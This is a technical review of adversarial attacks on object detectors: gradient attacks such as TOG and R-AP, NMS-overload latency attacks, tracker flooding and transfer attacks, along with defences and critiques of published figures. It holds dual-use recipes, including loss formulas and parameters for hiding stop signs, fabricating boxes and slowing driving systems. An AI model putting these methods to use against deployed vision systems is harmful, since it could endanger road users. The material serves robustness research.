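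These results required the weights of the backbone and the RPN but not those of the second stage. Li and colleagues therefore hoped that R-AP would work on many detectors with an RPN, but it was much less effective on those with a different backbone.

### TOG: training in reverse

Chow and colleagues describe TOG as training in reverse because it keeps the detector's weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the gradient of the detector's training loss. TOG doesn't need an RPN, so it also works on one-stage detectors.

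In their companion paper, Chow and colleagues write the attack in four forms:

- untargeted: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, O)) )
- vanishing: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(xₜ, ∅)) )
- fabrication: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(xₜ, ∅)) )
- mislabelling: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, O\*)) )

L is the full training loss and L_obj is its objectness part. O is the list of real objects, ∅ is an empty list, and O\* is the list of objects with changed labels but the same boxes.

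Vanishing and fabrication attacks use the same loss with opposite signs. The loss compares the detector's output with an empty list of objects, so the target for every candidate box's objectness score o is 0, and each box contributes −log(1 − o). The slope of that term with respect to the raw score is o. A box with a score of 0.9 therefore has 900 times as much weight in the gradient as one with a score of 0.001, so the vanishing attack concentrates on boxes detected as objects. Fabrication pushes all the scores up, and an empty box gains weight as its score rises.

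The untargeted attack raises the objectness, position and class losses together. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) instead defines separate attacks on the class loss and the position loss, whose gradients can conflict.

The two papers define some of these attacks differently. In *TOG*, the vanishing attack lowers the full loss for an empty list of objects, not just the objectness loss. This makes no difference for YOLOv3, because no anchor has a matching object, so the class and position terms disappear and only the objectness term for background boxes remains. The constant that multiplies this term has no effect, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. For Faster R-CNN, using the full loss can make a difference, because it also falls when the second stage labels proposals as background.

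The definitions of fabrication differ more. In *TOG*, the attack raises the full loss for the objects the detector originally reported. This raises the scores of empty boxes, but it also lowers the scores of the reported objects and disturbs their labels and positions. The formula is the same as in the companion paper's untargeted attack, except that it uses reported objects instead of real ones. Results for "TOG fabrication" may therefore come from two different attacks.

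The mAP figures below come from *TOG*. All the attacks used ε = 0.031, and all but the universal attack used ten steps of 0.008. In the mislabelling columns, "near" means the attacker chose each object's second most likely class as the target, and "far" means the attacker chose the least likely.

| Detector and test set | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, near | Mislabelling, far | Universal |
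|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43% | 0.31% | 1.41% | 4.58% | 1.73% | 14.16% |
| YOLOv3 with MobileNet, VOC | 72.51% | 0.58% | 3.37% | 3.75% | 0.45% | 20.44% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09% | 5.58% | 7.34% | 2.81% | 0.78% | 31.80% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83% | 9.90% | 8.34% | 2.22% | 0.77% | 46.17% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.89% | 0.51% | 5.89% | 7.02% | 0.90% | 12.73% |

Targeting a dissimilar label lowered mAP more than targeting a similar one in every row of the table, even though it should be easier to turn a dog into a cat than into an aeroplane. An attack lowers mAP whenever it destroys the correct label, whether or not the target label replaces it, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the detectors reported the dissimilar label more often.

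The universal attack uses one perturbation for every image, which Chow and colleagues computed from 12,800 training images. For each training image, the algorithm finds a small change that helps make the objects vanish, adds it to the shared perturbation, and trims the result to the budget. Computing the perturbation is slow, but adding it to an image took only 0.00136 seconds for the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, compared with 0.37 seconds for computing a new vanishing attack. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame, so on that hardware only the universal attack could keep up with a live feed.

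TOG's fabrication attack doesn't let the attacker choose which false objects appear, and its mislabelling attack needs an object to relabel. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make a detector report a chosen object, such as a cat, in any image. The attacker takes a second photograph that contains a cat and alters the victim image until its internal features resemble those of the cat. Two sets of weights pick out the feature channels that matter most for the class "cat" and the positions where the features respond most strongly. TOG's general formula seems to allow this kind of attack too, since an attacker could add a cat's box to the target list and the training loss would then match an anchor to it, although Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier targeted attacks can't be applied directly to images without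 objects. For comparison, they built a variant of earlier attacks, including TOG, and report that their own method performed better on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5.

### Hiding one object by altering another

A detector's prediction for one object depends on pixels outside that object. In Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, for example, the RPN's 228-pixel window for a small stop sign may also include much of a nearby bench. An attacker might therefore be able to hide the sign by changing only the bench.

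Li and Shafto (2024) tested this idea in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*. They are concerned with proving intent. In their example, a sticker on a bench makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign and hit a pedestrian, and the culprit says the sticker was only art.

One study used TOG but restricted the perturbation to the box around another object, which could not overlap the target. To make the target vanish, it removed the target from the list of desired detections and kept everything else. This vanishing attack used the objectness loss on YOLOv3, the class loss (which includes background) on SSD and RetinaNet, and both the RPN's objectness loss and the second stage's class loss on Faster R-CNN.

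The main experiment tested five detectors trained on COCO: YOLOv3, SSD, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN (a two-stage design with extra rounds of refinement). For each combination of detector, attack and number of steps, Li and Shafto drew 4,000 test images and randomly picked two correctly detected objects in each, one to alter and one to target. Pixels inside the altered object's box could change by any amount, even from black to white. Limiting the change to 0.05 of the full pixel range, or about 13 levels out of 255, made the attacks only slightly less successful.

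All three kinds of attack (vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted) had some success on all five detectors, and vanishing worked more often than mislabelling on each. Attacks succeeded more often with more steps (up to about 200), a larger altered object, a shorter distance between that object and the target, and a target detected with lower confidence. After 200 steps, the odds of a vanishing attack succeeding on Faster R-CNN were about a tenth of those on YOLOv3.

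A real attacker would choose favourable conditions, so Li and Shafto repeated the test with targets whose confidence was below 0.5 and with altered objects that filled more than a quarter of the image and lay close to the target. Vanishing and mislabelling then succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. On the other three detectors, the untargeted attack disrupted the chosen object more than 60% of the time. These conditions are very generous, though, because a detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.3, so an attack could hide an object with a score of 0.35 by reducing it by slightly more than 0.05.

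They also tried altering a square region next to the target instead of a real object. Vanishing attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD succeeded nearly every time when the square's sides were more than half as long as the image's and the gap between square and target was less than 5% of the image's length. Hiding one object this way meant altering more than a quarter of the image. For most combinations of detector and attack, altering a real object worked less well than altering an arbitrary region of similar size and distance.

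Li and Shafto recommend two-stage detectors as a defence, but their results make that advice doubtful. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, was as resistant as the two-stage models. They attribute this to its focal loss, which gives less weight to easy background examples during training. However, the backbone could explain the whole pattern, because RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN all used a ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid, while YOLOv3 and SSD used other backbones.

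The experiments show the effect in digital images when the attacker has the detector's weights. They are weaker evidence that the sticker on the bench would work, because it would have to survive printing and changes in viewpoint. In a digital file, someone who can alter the bench can usually alter the sign too, so the indirect route is useful only if investigators are likely to find the change.

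### A weaker result for TOG

Nguyen and colleagues tested three forms of TOG against other attacks, with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 10/255. They used all 5,000 COCO validation images and pretrained models from MMDetection. The table gives mAP after each attack. DPatch and DPAttack change only part of the image and had no perturbation budget.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
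| None | 58.1% | 52.8% |
| TOG, untargeted | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| TOG, vanishing | 40.2% | 32.1% |
| TOG, fabrication | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| EBAD, computed on the victim | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| DPAttack | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| DPatch | 54.4% | 50.7% |

Untargeted TOG was the strongest attack on both detectors. Nguyen and colleagues report that it lowered mAP by 55.59% on Faster R-CNN and 60.22% on YOLOv3, but YOLOv3's fall from 52.8% to 21.7% is a reduction of 58.9%. They also report a 14.77% reduction for the fabrication attack on Faster R-CNN, but their mAP scores give 22.5%. They seem to have calculated the 14.77% from YOLOv3's clean score by mistake.

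These falls are much smaller than the ones *TOG* reports. On COCO, its untargeted attack lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 93.5%. The results for the vanishing attack differ even more, with a fall of 99% in *TOG* and 39% in the later test.

Neither the dataset nor the IoU threshold can explain this. Both comparisons use COCO. Li and Shafto list the COCO averages of MMDetection's YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as 33.7% and 37.4%, so Nguyen and colleagues' clean scores of 52.8% and 58.1% must be for a threshold of 0.5. The clean score of 54.16% in the companion paper is in the same range.

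The later test also changed the images more. Its PSNR of 32.1 dB on YOLOv3 corresponds to a typical change of 6.3 levels per colour value, compared with about 5.1 in the companion paper, calculated from its L2 distance.

Different weights may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In the companion paper, untargeted TOG reduced mAP to below 4% for all five detectors on VOC and for YOLOv3 on COCO.

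The most likely cause is a difference in the code. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results from their rewritten version may differ from the originals. Li and Shafto, who also ran TOG in MMDetection, explain that MMDetection's models supply gradients only in training mode. People use detectors in testing mode, which can behave differently. Li and Shafto therefore reset the model after every step so that the gradients would suit testing mode. An attack without this precaution might follow gradients for a slightly different network.

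Resizing the images after attacking them may also have weakened the attack in the later test. Chow and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations for YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, which reduced mAP on VOC to 0.56%. When they shrank the attacked images, mAP rose to 14.93% at 384 by 384 and 25.26% at 352 by 352.

Neither explanation accounts for why the vanishing attack in particular became so weak, but the confidence threshold might. Lower scores alone don't reduce mAP if the boxes keep their ranking, so objects that would have vanished in ordinary use can still count as detected when the threshold is very low.

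The original results are better evidence of what TOG can do in a setup that suits it, while the later results suggest that its strength depends on details that a published formula leaves out.

### DAG, R-AP and TOG compared

The times in this table are from Chow and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN.

| | DAG | R-AP | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part attacked | Second-stage class scores | RPN objectness and offsets | The training loss, or part of it |
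| Detectors it was designed for | Two-stage | Two-stage | One-stage and two-stage |
| Limit on the perturbation | Number of steps only | PSNR of 30 dB | L∞ budget |
| Steps | More than 30 | More than 30 | 10 |
| Seconds per image | 7.99 | 4.04 | 1.68 |

TOG is faster mainly because it takes fewer steps. Excluding the 0.14 seconds needed for ordinary detection, each TOG step took about 0.15 seconds and each R-AP step at most 0.13. DAG's steps took up to 0.26 seconds, perhaps because it uses a much larger set of proposals.

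DAG works on one-stage detectors, with a success rate above 90% in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*. R-AP could presumably be adapted to them too, because it needs objectness scores and offsets, and YOLOv3 predicts both for every anchor. The shape loss couldn't shift the boxes as far, because the centre of a YOLOv3 box can't leave its grid cell, which is at most 32 pixels wide for a 416-pixel input. The box's size has no such limit, and raising both size outputs by 0.35 doubles the box's area, which is enough to halve its IoU with an object it fitted exactly.

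Jayasundara and colleagues group all three with attacks that target proposals, anchors or objectness, and point out that transformer-based detectors such as DETR have no such targets. This description fits R-AP, and TOG's vanishing and fabrication forms in the companion paper. TOG's untargeted form, however, needs only a training loss with a gradient, which DETR also has. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFOG, an attack designed for transformer-based detectors. AFOG also attacks a detection loss, and adds a learned map that concentrates the perturbation on vulnerable parts of the image. Ling Liu worked on both AFOG and TOG. With the same budget and number of steps as TOG, AFOG lowered DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1% to 4.1%.

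## Attacking the step that removes duplicate boxes

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes boxes based only on their scores and coordinates. An attacker can change both, even though NMS passes no gradient back to the pixels. Such changes can leave duplicates in the output, replace a good box with a bad one, or give NMS so many boxes that the detector slows down.

### Shrinking boxes so that duplicates survive

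Suppose a detector puts three boxes around one dog. Each is 100 pixels square, and their centres lie in a row, 10 pixels apart. Boxes A, B and C have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a kept box is above 0.45, a common default for YOLO models. An attack then shrinks every box to 24 pixels square without moving its centre.

| Pair | IoU at 100 pixels | IoU at 24 pixels |
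|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Before the attack, NMS keeps box A and deletes B and C as duplicates. The attack shrinks all three boxes until they overlap too little to count as duplicates, so NMS keeps them all. In an anchor-based detector, lowering each box's two size outputs by about 1.43 reduces its width and height from 100 to 100 × e^−1.43 ≈ 24. Each small box covers less than 6% of the dog, so the detector reports three false objects and misses the real one.

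*Daedalus* does this to thousands of boxes at once. Its preferred loss is

f₃ = average of [ (sᵢ − 1)² + (wᵢhᵢ / WH)² ]

where sᵢ is a box's confidence, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The attacker chooses which classes to include, and the average covers the boxes labelled with those classes. The first term pushes confidence towards 1, so that boxes pass the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks them. For a box 100 pixels square with a confidence of 0.3, in an image 416 pixels square, the first term is 0.49 and the second is about 0.003. The loss therefore gives little weight to box size until confidence is close to 1.

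Daedalus also tested two losses that target overlap more directly. The first, f₁, penalised the IoU of every pair of boxes, and the second, f₂, penalised box size and closeness between centres. Both are slow to compute because YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates form up to 56.7 million pairs. On ten COCO images, f₁ took an average of 2,376 seconds per image, f₂ took 1,549 and the simpler loss, f₃, took 1,337. The simpler loss also succeeded most often, but success meant reducing a loss by a chosen percentage, and the same percentage may not mean the same thing for each loss.

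Against YOLOv3, even the weakest setting of Daedalus made at least 90% of the reported boxes false, and the strongest settings reached 99.9%. Without the attack, mAP was between 45% and 59%, depending on the NMS limit. The attack cut it to 17.8% or less, and to zero at most settings. Making the attack stronger, by requiring the loss to fall by 70% instead of 30%, raised the average distortion of the image 19-fold.

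Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, didn't help. Like standard NMS, it uses overlap to identify duplicates, so it hardly lowers the scores of boxes that barely touch.

### Making a badly placed box win

ShiftAttack, which promotes badly placed boxes, works because NMS keeps the highest-scoring box in a cluster even if another fits the object better.

For example, a pedestrian might fill a box 100 pixels square. One candidate, shifted 5 pixels to the right, has an IoU of 0.90 with the pedestrian and a score of 0.9. Another, shifted 40 pixels to the right, has an IoU of 0.43 and a score of 0.6. The candidates have an IoU of 0.48 with each other, so NMS with a limit of 0.45 keeps the first and deletes the second. If an attack raises the second score to 0.95 without moving either box, NMS keeps the second and deletes the first, and the detector misplaces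 the pedestrian.

This trick works only if the bad box overlaps the good one by more than the NMS limit. At a limit of 0.5, NMS would keep both boxes in the example, and the detector would still report the good box alongside the bad one. The attack would then also have to push the good box below the confidence threshold, or promote a third box that overlaps it more than the bad box does.

### Why extra candidates cause delay

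Delay attacks are hardly a problem for image classifiers, because an ordinary classifier performs the same multiplications for every image of a given size. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions, such as networks that stop early on easy images and hardware that skips multiplications by zero. A detector's network is much like a classifier's in this respect. *Phantom Sponges* reports an attempt to slow YOLO's network by making more of its neurons active, which failed because most were already active on ordinary images. Its later attack targets NMS, where the amount of work depends on what the image contains.

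If n candidates enter NMS and none overlaps another enough for deletion, NMS compares the first with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2, and so on. The total is

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2

so doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the comparisons. *Phantom Sponges* calls the worst case factorial, which would be vastly slower, but the sum is only quadratic.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overload* that common GPU code calculates the IoU of every pair of boxes before deleting any, so the work is quadratic in the number of boxes, however many survive. A sequential program would need only n − 1 comparisons if the first of n boxes deleted all the others.

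### Phantom Sponges

*Phantom Sponges* uses a universal perturbation, so it can run on live video. It combines three losses:

- For each candidate with a confidence s below the threshold of 0.25, the first loss adds 0.25 − s. It ignores candidates that have already passed, so the perturbation spends no effort on raising them further.
- The second is the average area of the boxes that enter NMS.
- The third preserves real detections. For each box that the detector reported on the clean image, it adds 1 minus the best IoU with any box reported after the attack.

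The main version of the attack raises scores for a single class, "car". When NMS runs separately for each class, this keeps the number of comparisons high, whereas splitting the candidates evenly among COCO's 80 classes would cut it about 80-fold. Some implementations instead shift each class's boxes to a separate area and process all the boxes together, so the choice of class affects speed much less.

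The researchers computed perturbations for YOLOv5s, a small YOLOv5 model, on 1,500 driving images and tested them on 500 others. The table gives averages, and the number of pairs is calculated from the average number of candidates. The balanced version has an L2 budget of 30. The strongest version has an L2 budget of 70 and omits the loss term that preserves real detections.

| Version | Candidates | Pairs | NMS time | Original objects still found |
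|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 3,160 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 40 million | 13 ms | 77% |
| Strongest | 19,200 | 184 million | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Between the last two rows, the number of pairs grows by a factor of 4.6 but NMS time grows only by a factor of 2.9, presumably because a GPU compares many pairs at once and part of the NMS time doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

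In a test on 15 video clips, the strongest version raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, cutting the frame rate from about 40 to 16 per second. The researchers call this a 251% increase, but the attacked videos took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%. They ran their experiments on an NVIDIA Quadro T1000 GPU and an Intel Core i7 CPU.

The attack can't cause its largest slowdown while preserving most real detections. A version that balances the two raised total processing time by only 45%. The attack also depends on objects appearing in predictable places. In driving images, the perturbation could add false cars at the sides without adding any in the centre. On the more varied photographs of PASCAL VOC, the balanced settings produced only 3,000 candidates and kept 72% of the original objects.

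### Later attacks and measured slowdowns

*Overload* drops the losses for box size and overlap and only raises confidence. It also divides the image into a grid and concentrates the perturbation on cells with room for more false objects.

Chen and colleagues varied the NMS limit to test whether the number of surviving boxes affects processing time. On attacked images, a limit of 0 left a median of about 550 boxes, and detection and NMS together took 200 milliseconds. A limit of 1 deleted nothing and left over 24,000 boxes, but the time rose only to 245 milliseconds. Shrinking the boxes is therefore essential for Daedalus, which is designed to leave false boxes in the output, but adds little to an attack meant only to cause delay. However, *Phantom Sponges* found that its size loss increased NMS time among perturbations with similar numbers of candidates.

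The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. When every image was adversarial, Overload raised YOLOv5s's average time per image from 23 to 230 milliseconds on a Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the time rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds, and on a GTX 1080 Ti from 11 to 62. Attacking only a quarter of the images still cut the Jetson's frame rate from 43.5 to 12.3 frames per second.

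Researchers disagree about where the extra time goes. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) found that small devices spend it mostly on calculation, while on desktop GPUs the bottleneck is transferring data between the GPU and CPU. *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) attributes it to minor page faults, which occur when a program uses memory that the operating system hasn't yet mapped for it. Both explanations fit a program that suddenly needs a huge table of comparisons between boxes. YOLOv5 can output 25,200 candidates, and a 25,200 by 25,200 table takes 79 megabytes even at one bit per entry.

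Other attacks extend the delay to the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame. *SlowTrack* (2023) attacks detection and tracking together and reports a vehicle crash rate of 95%, but states that it is unclear whether the attack works in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) uses a projector to put a universal perturbation into the scene and reports an average latency of 2.5 seconds across several driving systems. It also reports that an earlier attempt with printed patches caused no delay.

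An attacker may be able to slow down a detector without changing the image. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla et al. (2025) used a hardware fault to change 31 bits in memory, which increased latency by up to 20.4 times. Defences that check only for altered pixels would miss this attack.

### Caps, faster code and training

The simplest defense is to cap the number of candidates that enter NMS. A cap of 1,000 limits NMS to 499,500 comparisons, compared with 317.5 million for all 25,200 of YOLOv5's candidates. The cap has to come before NMS because a limit on how many boxes the detector finally reports wouldn't stop NMS from comparing thousands first. Gu, Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish limits on the work entering a stage from limits on the results leaving it.

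*Phantom Sponges* objects that a cap may serve the attacker by deleting real objects, and Wang and colleagues point out that a low cap could do the same in a crowded scene without an attack. Both objections are fair, but a cap may still suit some uses. Clean driving images averaged only 80 candidates, so most should fall well below a cap of 1,000. If the cap keeps the highest-scoring candidates, whether real objects are kept also depends on the attack. Phantom Sponges raises the scores of false candidates only to the threshold of 0.25, so a real car with a score of 0.8 should stay near the top of the list. Daedalus pushes false scores towards 1 and could displace the car.

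A time limit is a cruder defense. It caps the delay, but the detector may return nothing for the frame, which is also a failure of availability. Chen and colleagues add that some systems process images in batches and skip the rest of a batch if one attacked image uses up the time.

Changing the code may avoid this choice between delay and lost objects. *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* proposes an algorithm that picks the best implementation of NMS for the system's current state. A later thesis, *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (Chen, 2025), still identifies duplicate removal as the main vulnerability and page faults as the main contributor to the added time. Faster code reduces the time spent on each false candidate but leaves the false detections in the output.

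Wang and colleagues try to stop the false candidates from appearing. Their method, Underload, trains the detector on images with perturbations that raise its objectness loss. They found that latency attacks create false objects in the background more easily than on real objects, so Underload masks out the perturbation over much of each real object. This concentrates training on the background and does less damage to accuracy on unattacked images.

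On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv5s on PASCAL VOC, COCO and driving images from Berkeley DeepDrive.

| Test set | Clean, ordinary model | Clean, Underload | Phantom Sponges, ordinary model | Phantom Sponges, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3% | 68.9% | 7.5% | 61.3% |
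| COCO | 51.3% | 43.6% | 8.8% | 36.9% |
| Driving | 50.7% | 34.6% | 7.6% | 25.1% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the VOC result, where the defence lowers clean mAP by 4.4 points. On driving images, where delay is probably most dangerous, the drop is 16.1 points, almost a third of the detector's accuracy when it isn't under attack. A cap seems to sacrifice less accuracy in that setting if the only goal is to keep the detector on time, but unlike Underload, it doesn't improve the remaining boxes.

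The slowdown also depends on how many candidates a model can produce. With the speed-optimised TensorRT software on a Jetson Orin NX, Overload raised YOLOv5s's time from 19.2 to 87.7 milliseconds, but YOLOv8s's only from 18.2 to 21.7. YOLOv8 produces at most 8,400 candidates, a third of YOLOv5's maximum, so its maximum number of pairs is about a ninth of YOLOv5's.

### Detectors without NMS

DETR, RT-DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 have no NMS to overload, because they are trained to make one prediction per object. Wang and colleagues timed DETR and RT-DETR on images with up to 100 objects and found no significant change in speed.

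But a car or surveillance system usually passes the detector's output to a tracker, whose computation still depends on the number of boxes. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tracking step. A tracker compares every new detection with every existing track, then searches for the best overall matching. In one driving frame, the attack raised the number of detections from 7 to 40. If the number of tracks rose in the same way, the comparisons would increase from 49 (7 × 7) to 1,600 (40 × 40). False tracks also persist for several frames after their detections disappear, so the work can accumulate.

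TrackFlood's loss raises the number of detections above the threshold and spreads them across the image, because nearby boxes may merge into one track. Gu and colleagues tested universal perturbations for YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on a Jetson AGX Orin. The time spent on detection stayed within 1% of normal in every test.

With a budget of 8/255 and the ByteTrack tracker, detection and tracking together took 1.47 times as long for YOLOv10, 1.18 times for YOLO26 and 1.09 times for RT-DETR. No frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline for video at 30 frames per second. At 32/255, YOLOv10 with ByteTrack took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline on 62% of frames. With the OC-SORT tracker, it took 13.5 times as long and every frame was late. YOLO26's slowdown levelled off sooner, rising only from 3.08 to 3.10 times with ByteTrack when the budget doubled from 16/255 to 32/255.

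Removing NMS therefore removes the delay inside the detector, and at the smaller budget the tracker adds only a modest delay. Gu and colleagues also tested capping the number of detections that enter the tracker. The cap restored most of the lost speed, but it discarded many detections on clean images too.

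## Whether an attack made on one detector works on another

An attacker who wants to fool a commercial detector usually doesn't have its weights, so a perturbation made on a surrogate model has to transfer to the victim. The two models can differ in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the first three kinds of transfer below, and Winter and colleagues tested the last.

- Transfer across training data: the detectors have the same design and backbone but learned from different images.
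- Transfer across backbones: the design is the same, but a different network supplies the features.
- Transfer across architectures: the designs differ, as with Faster R-CNN and SSD.
- Transfer across implementations: the detectors are nominally the same model but come from different software.

The weighted-sum argument gives a rough idea of how much two models need to have in common for an attack to transfer. A gradient-sign perturbation moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. Suppose the victim's gradient has the same sign for a share p of those values, and all the values matter equally. Changing those values raises the victim's loss and changing the others lowers it, so the perturbation has 2p − 1 times the effect of one computed on the victim. If 55% of the signs agree, it has 10% of that effect. Random noise of the same size typically has about 0.3%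 of it on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A transferred attack can therefore be far weaker than a white-box attack and still do much more damage than noise.

### Copies of the same model

Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on four Faster R-CNN detectors and tested each set of perturbations on the other three. They also tested every set on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with a ResNet-50 backbone. The table gives mAP on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. "07" means the detector was trained on VOC 2007, and "07+12" means VOC 2007 and 2012.

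| Perturbation computed on | ZFNet, 07 | ZFNet, 07+12 | VGG-16, 07 | VGG-16, 07+12 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70% | 61.07% | 69.14% | 72.07% | 76.40% |
| ZFNet, 07 | 3.61% | 22.15% | 66.01% | 69.47% | 74.01% |
| ZFNet, 07+12 | 13.14% | 1.95% | 64.61% | 68.17% | 72.29% |
| VGG-16, 07 | 56.41% | 59.31% | 5.92% | 48.05% | 72.84% |
| VGG-16, 07+12 | 56.09% | 58.58% | 31.84% | 3.36% | 70.55% |
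| Sum of the two 07+12 perturbations | 13.15% | 2.13% | 28.92% | 4.28% | 63.93% |

Whether a DAG perturbation works on another detector depends much more on a shared backbone than on shared training data. Perturbations made on one ZFNet detector lowered the mean average precision of a second ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%. The same perturbations lowered the score of a VGG-16 detector, trained on the same images as the first detector, only from 69.14% to 66.01%.

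The larger training set contains the smaller one, which could exaggerate the transfer between detectors trained on them. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two ZFNet detectors trained on separate images. Perturbations made on each detector still lowered the other's mAP, from 56.03% to 25.40% in one direction and from 58.70% to 30.41% in the other.

Sharing a backbone even seems to matter more than sharing a task. On a smaller set of 687 images, Xie and colleagues attacked the VGG-16 detector with perturbations from a VGG-16 segmentation network, which labels pixels rather than drawing boxes. The detector's mAP fell from 68.88% to 56.33%. Perturbations from the ZFNet version of Faster R-CNN, also a detector, lowered it only to 66.63%.

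Two detectors can share a design and a backbone and still respond very differently to the same attack. Under untargeted TOG, the YOLOv3 supplied with TOG had an mAP of 1.88%, while MMDetection's YOLOv3 had 59.47%. Winter and colleagues found similar gaps with TOG's other forms. Under the vanishing attack, for example, the mAPs were 17.22% and 66.87%.

Differences in how closely the copies matched could explain why DAG transferred between them and TOG did not. DAG's two ZFNet detectors probably ran on the same code and started from the same pretrained backbone. TOG's two YOLOv3 models came from different software and may differ in their weights, training images and input size. Chow and colleagues found that shrinking the attacked images weakened TOG on YOLOv3, so a different input size could account for some of the loss. Knowing only that a product uses "YOLOv3" may therefore not be enough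 to make an attack that works on it.

### Adding perturbations together

Xie and colleagues suggest that perturbations made for different backbones are roughly orthogonal, so a pattern made for one hardly affects another. In the sign argument, this corresponds to p being close to one half. If they are right, an attacker can add several patterns together, and each backbone will be affected mainly by its own.

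The last row of the DAG table fits this idea. The summed perturbation did about as much damage to the ZFNet detectors as the ZFNet pattern alone, and about as much to the VGG-16 detectors as the VGG-16 pattern alone. The two patterns lowered R-FCN's mAP by 4.1 and 5.9 points separately, and by 12.5 points together. Shuffling the rows and columns of the sum removed nearly all of the effect, so the extra damage didn't come simply from adding more noise.

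R-AP, which attacks region proposals, shows the same pattern. Li and colleagues computed it on Faster R-CNN with five backbones. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the attack computed with VGG-16 lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP to 5.1%, but lowered the ResNet-101 detector's only from 63.5% to 52.7%. The attack computed with ResNet-50 was no more effective against the ResNet-101 detector, lowering its mAP to 52.8%. R-AP may therefore transfer no better between backbones from the same family than between backbones from different families.

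Li and colleagues then added all five perturbations together and halved the sum to limit the distortion. This combination lowered R-FCN's score from 60.1% to 47.0%, even though R-FCN wasn't used to make it. The best single perturbation lowered the score to 52.0%. The combination still did best on R-FCN when they compared the attacks at equal PSNR, so its advantage isn't just due to a larger perturbation.

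The halving came with a weaker attack on the VGG-16 detector, which retained 37.5% under the combined attack, compared with 5.1% under its own perturbation. When the perturbation budget is fixed, each surrogate added to a simple sum leaves less of the budget for the others.

### Features, context and weighted surrogates

Later attacks target what detectors have in common. Faster R-CNN and FCOS, for instance, have very different output layers, but both depend on a backbone's features. An attacker can corrupt those features without knowing how the later layers use them.

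UEA, an early example, uses a feature loss that pushes the features of foreground objects towards random values, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) is more selective. It suppresses the features that matter most for an object and amplifies those nearby, which creates false detections. OSFD also uses data augmentation, altering the image while computing the attack, presumably so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact version of the image.

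The Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA) instead uses the fact that some objects often appear together. To make a detector label a car as a boat, CAA also changes the label of another object in the image, called a helper, to a class that often appears with boats. Detectors trained on similar photographs may have learned similar associations, so the changed context could support the wrong label in the victim as well as in the surrogates. CAA also uses several surrogates.

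EBAD adjusts its mix of surrogates to suit the victim. Its loss is a weighted sum,

L = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_M L_M, with α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M = 1

where Lₘ is the attack loss on surrogate m. EBAD computes a perturbation with one set of weights, sends the altered image to the victim, and uses the victim's loss to adjust the weights for the next round. A surrogate that resembles the victim can end up with more influence than it would have in a plain sum. Winter and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, because the attacker needs a loss value from the victim and not just its boxes.

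### Attacks that work on many detectors without transferring

An attack called "model-agnostic" may not transfer from one detector to another. *NumbOD*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, uses the term for an attack that an attacker can compute on detectors of many designs, but only with access to each target detector's weights.

NumbOD first picks the candidate boxes that best fit each object, choosing separately for the attack on position and the attack on class. One loss pulls the corners of the chosen boxes towards the top-left corner of the image, and another lowers the score of the true class while raising that of background. NumbOD also splits the image into fine detail (high spatial frequencies) and broad structure (low spatial frequencies), and a third loss rewards changes to the detail and penalises changes to the structure.

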